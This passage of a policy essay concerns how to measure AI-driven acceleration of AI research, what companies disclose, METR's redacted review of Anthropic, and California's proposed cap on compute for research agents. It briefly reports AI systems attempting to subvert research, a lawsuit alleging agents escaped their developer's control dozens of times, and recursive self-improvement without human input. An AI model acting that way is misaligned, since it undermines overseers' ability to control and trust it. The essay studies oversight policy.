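| 10. Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Whether wider use would be safe |
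| 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Current use, and perhaps uneven use |
| 12. Division of computing power among research activities | Current use |
| 13. Computing power's share of research spending | Current use |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without human approval | Work that company rules keep from AI |

Only the first two metrics directly measure what AI could do. Test scores depend heavily on the scaffold, and Chan and colleagues warn that they may show automation getting closer without showing how far away it is. Trials are more informative, especially if they are changed to compare scaffolds. A company could give one group of researchers its usual tools and another group the best scaffold anyone has found, with the same model for both. If the first group finishes 40 tasks in a month and the second finishes 60, the company is missing at least a 1.5-fold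 speedup on that kind of work.

Other metrics could help explain why a gain goes unused. If AI-written code has as few defects when people skim it as when they read every line, the company could safely check less. A permission list might show that agents are capable of restarting failed experiments but have to wait for a person to approve each restart. Differences in output between researchers are harder to interpret. When some get far more done than others with the same tools, the others may be underusing the tools, or the most productive may be better researchers.

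Retesting older models with newer tools would also help. Suppose a model solved 40% of a fixed set of research tasks in January, and the same model solves 60% in December with newer tools. Better tools could then have raised its January score by at least 20 percentage points. This measures an overhang after the fact, but several years of such results would show how large overhangs usually are.

The figures companies now share mostly describe how much they use AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, the letter says that the average OpenAI researcher now manages agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At OpenAI's public prices, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers'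 pay, excluding shares.

That is roughly a twelvefold increase in agent work, but it doesn't measure how much of the work was useful or how much more the agents could have done. Sarma and colleagues also found that neither leading AI companies nor their hardware suppliers systematically report how much of their research AI has automated, or how much improvement comes from ideas that AI proposed. The second figure would be particularly useful because outside tests found agents weak at proposing ideas.

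AISI's *Technical primer* warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. This is a reason for companies to start measuring their research pace before an overhang comes into use, because a company that starts after its pace has doubled will have no baseline.

AISI plans to draft standards on the transparency of automated research, which companies could adopt voluntarily. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI does not seek to impose requirements. Voluntary reporting can be incomplete. According to Way Into AI, California's attorney general alleged in a November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases.

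### How much should companies disclose?

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to publish evidence about an overhang. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. McCandlish said the risks that worry METR would get worse if other developers learned what was driving the speed-up and went faster too. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off, ETV Bharat reported.

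METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. So readers know what METR concluded but can't follow most of the reasoning. Outsiders can't settle Tadepalli's objection about computing power, for instance. METR said the public now has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

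McCandlish's argument is strongest if Anthropic has found better ways to use the kind of models its rivals already have. Within weeks, a rival could copy a scaffold or a way of organising agents. If the speed-up came mostly from stronger models, a list of causes would help rivals much less, because they would still have to train such models. But the redactions also protect a commercial lead, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for any redacted passage.

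Anthropic could publish figures without revealing its methods, such as how much extra computing power its researchers received or the range of its internal estimates of AI's contribution. These would help outsiders a great deal and competitors only a little. Publishing even a single number might encourage rivals to look for the method behind it, but Anthropic had already let METR announce that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

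More sensitive evidence could go to people who can act on it without publishing it. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of figures such as the division of computing power, perhaps with industry-wide totals. This works only if those who check the figures are independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them (quoted in CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

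### California's proposed cap

California has proposed a legal limit on AI research automation. Newsom's office announced the proposal on 18 November 2026 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. The underlying report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, comes from the state's Government Operations Agency, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also recommends mandatory safety standards, emergency shutdown orders and licensed evaluators who would give the state their unredacted findings. The legislature would have to pass these recommendations into law.

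Sources describe the proposed limit differently. The announcement, as carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. No company is known to do that today, so a cap on that alone would currently restrict nobody. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research, and that cap could apply immediately. In Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI called the proposal a ban, but a power to set a cap if the risk becomes unacceptable is much weaker than that.

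The cap may not become law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has pledged to act on the recommendations, but Wiblin, who supports the cap, notes that Becerra did not list it among the measures he welcomed. Wiblin also expects companies to bring legal challenges over free speech and California's power to regulate beyond its borders. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds majority, or pass it in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session ends. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom said in late November his administration had drafted legislation, and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days.

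Even a well-drafted cap on computing power would only partly control an overhang. Suppose the state makes a company halve the computing power it gives to research agents, and the company then finds a scaffold that gets four times as much work from each chip. The agents would do twice as much research as before, and the company would still be complying with the cap. Savings on this scale are plausible, at least for individual agents, since AIDE² shortened its agent's requests by more than a factor of four. The cap would still make the jump smaller, because the company couldn't add more chips at the same time. But the state would have to lower the cap as methods improved, so it would need to measure what the agents achieve as well as the chips they use.

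The law would also have to define AI research so that companies couldn't avoid the cap by calling the same work product development. That would be difficult, because companies can use the same coding agent to improve their products and the programs that train AI models.

Under the proposal, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, which may be too slow to catch a sudden change. At a steady rate, OpenAI's 100-fold shift of computing power towards coding agents in six months would be a tenfold increase between one quarterly report and the next. Officials would have a better chance to respond during such a change if companies had to notify the state within days whenever that share doubled.
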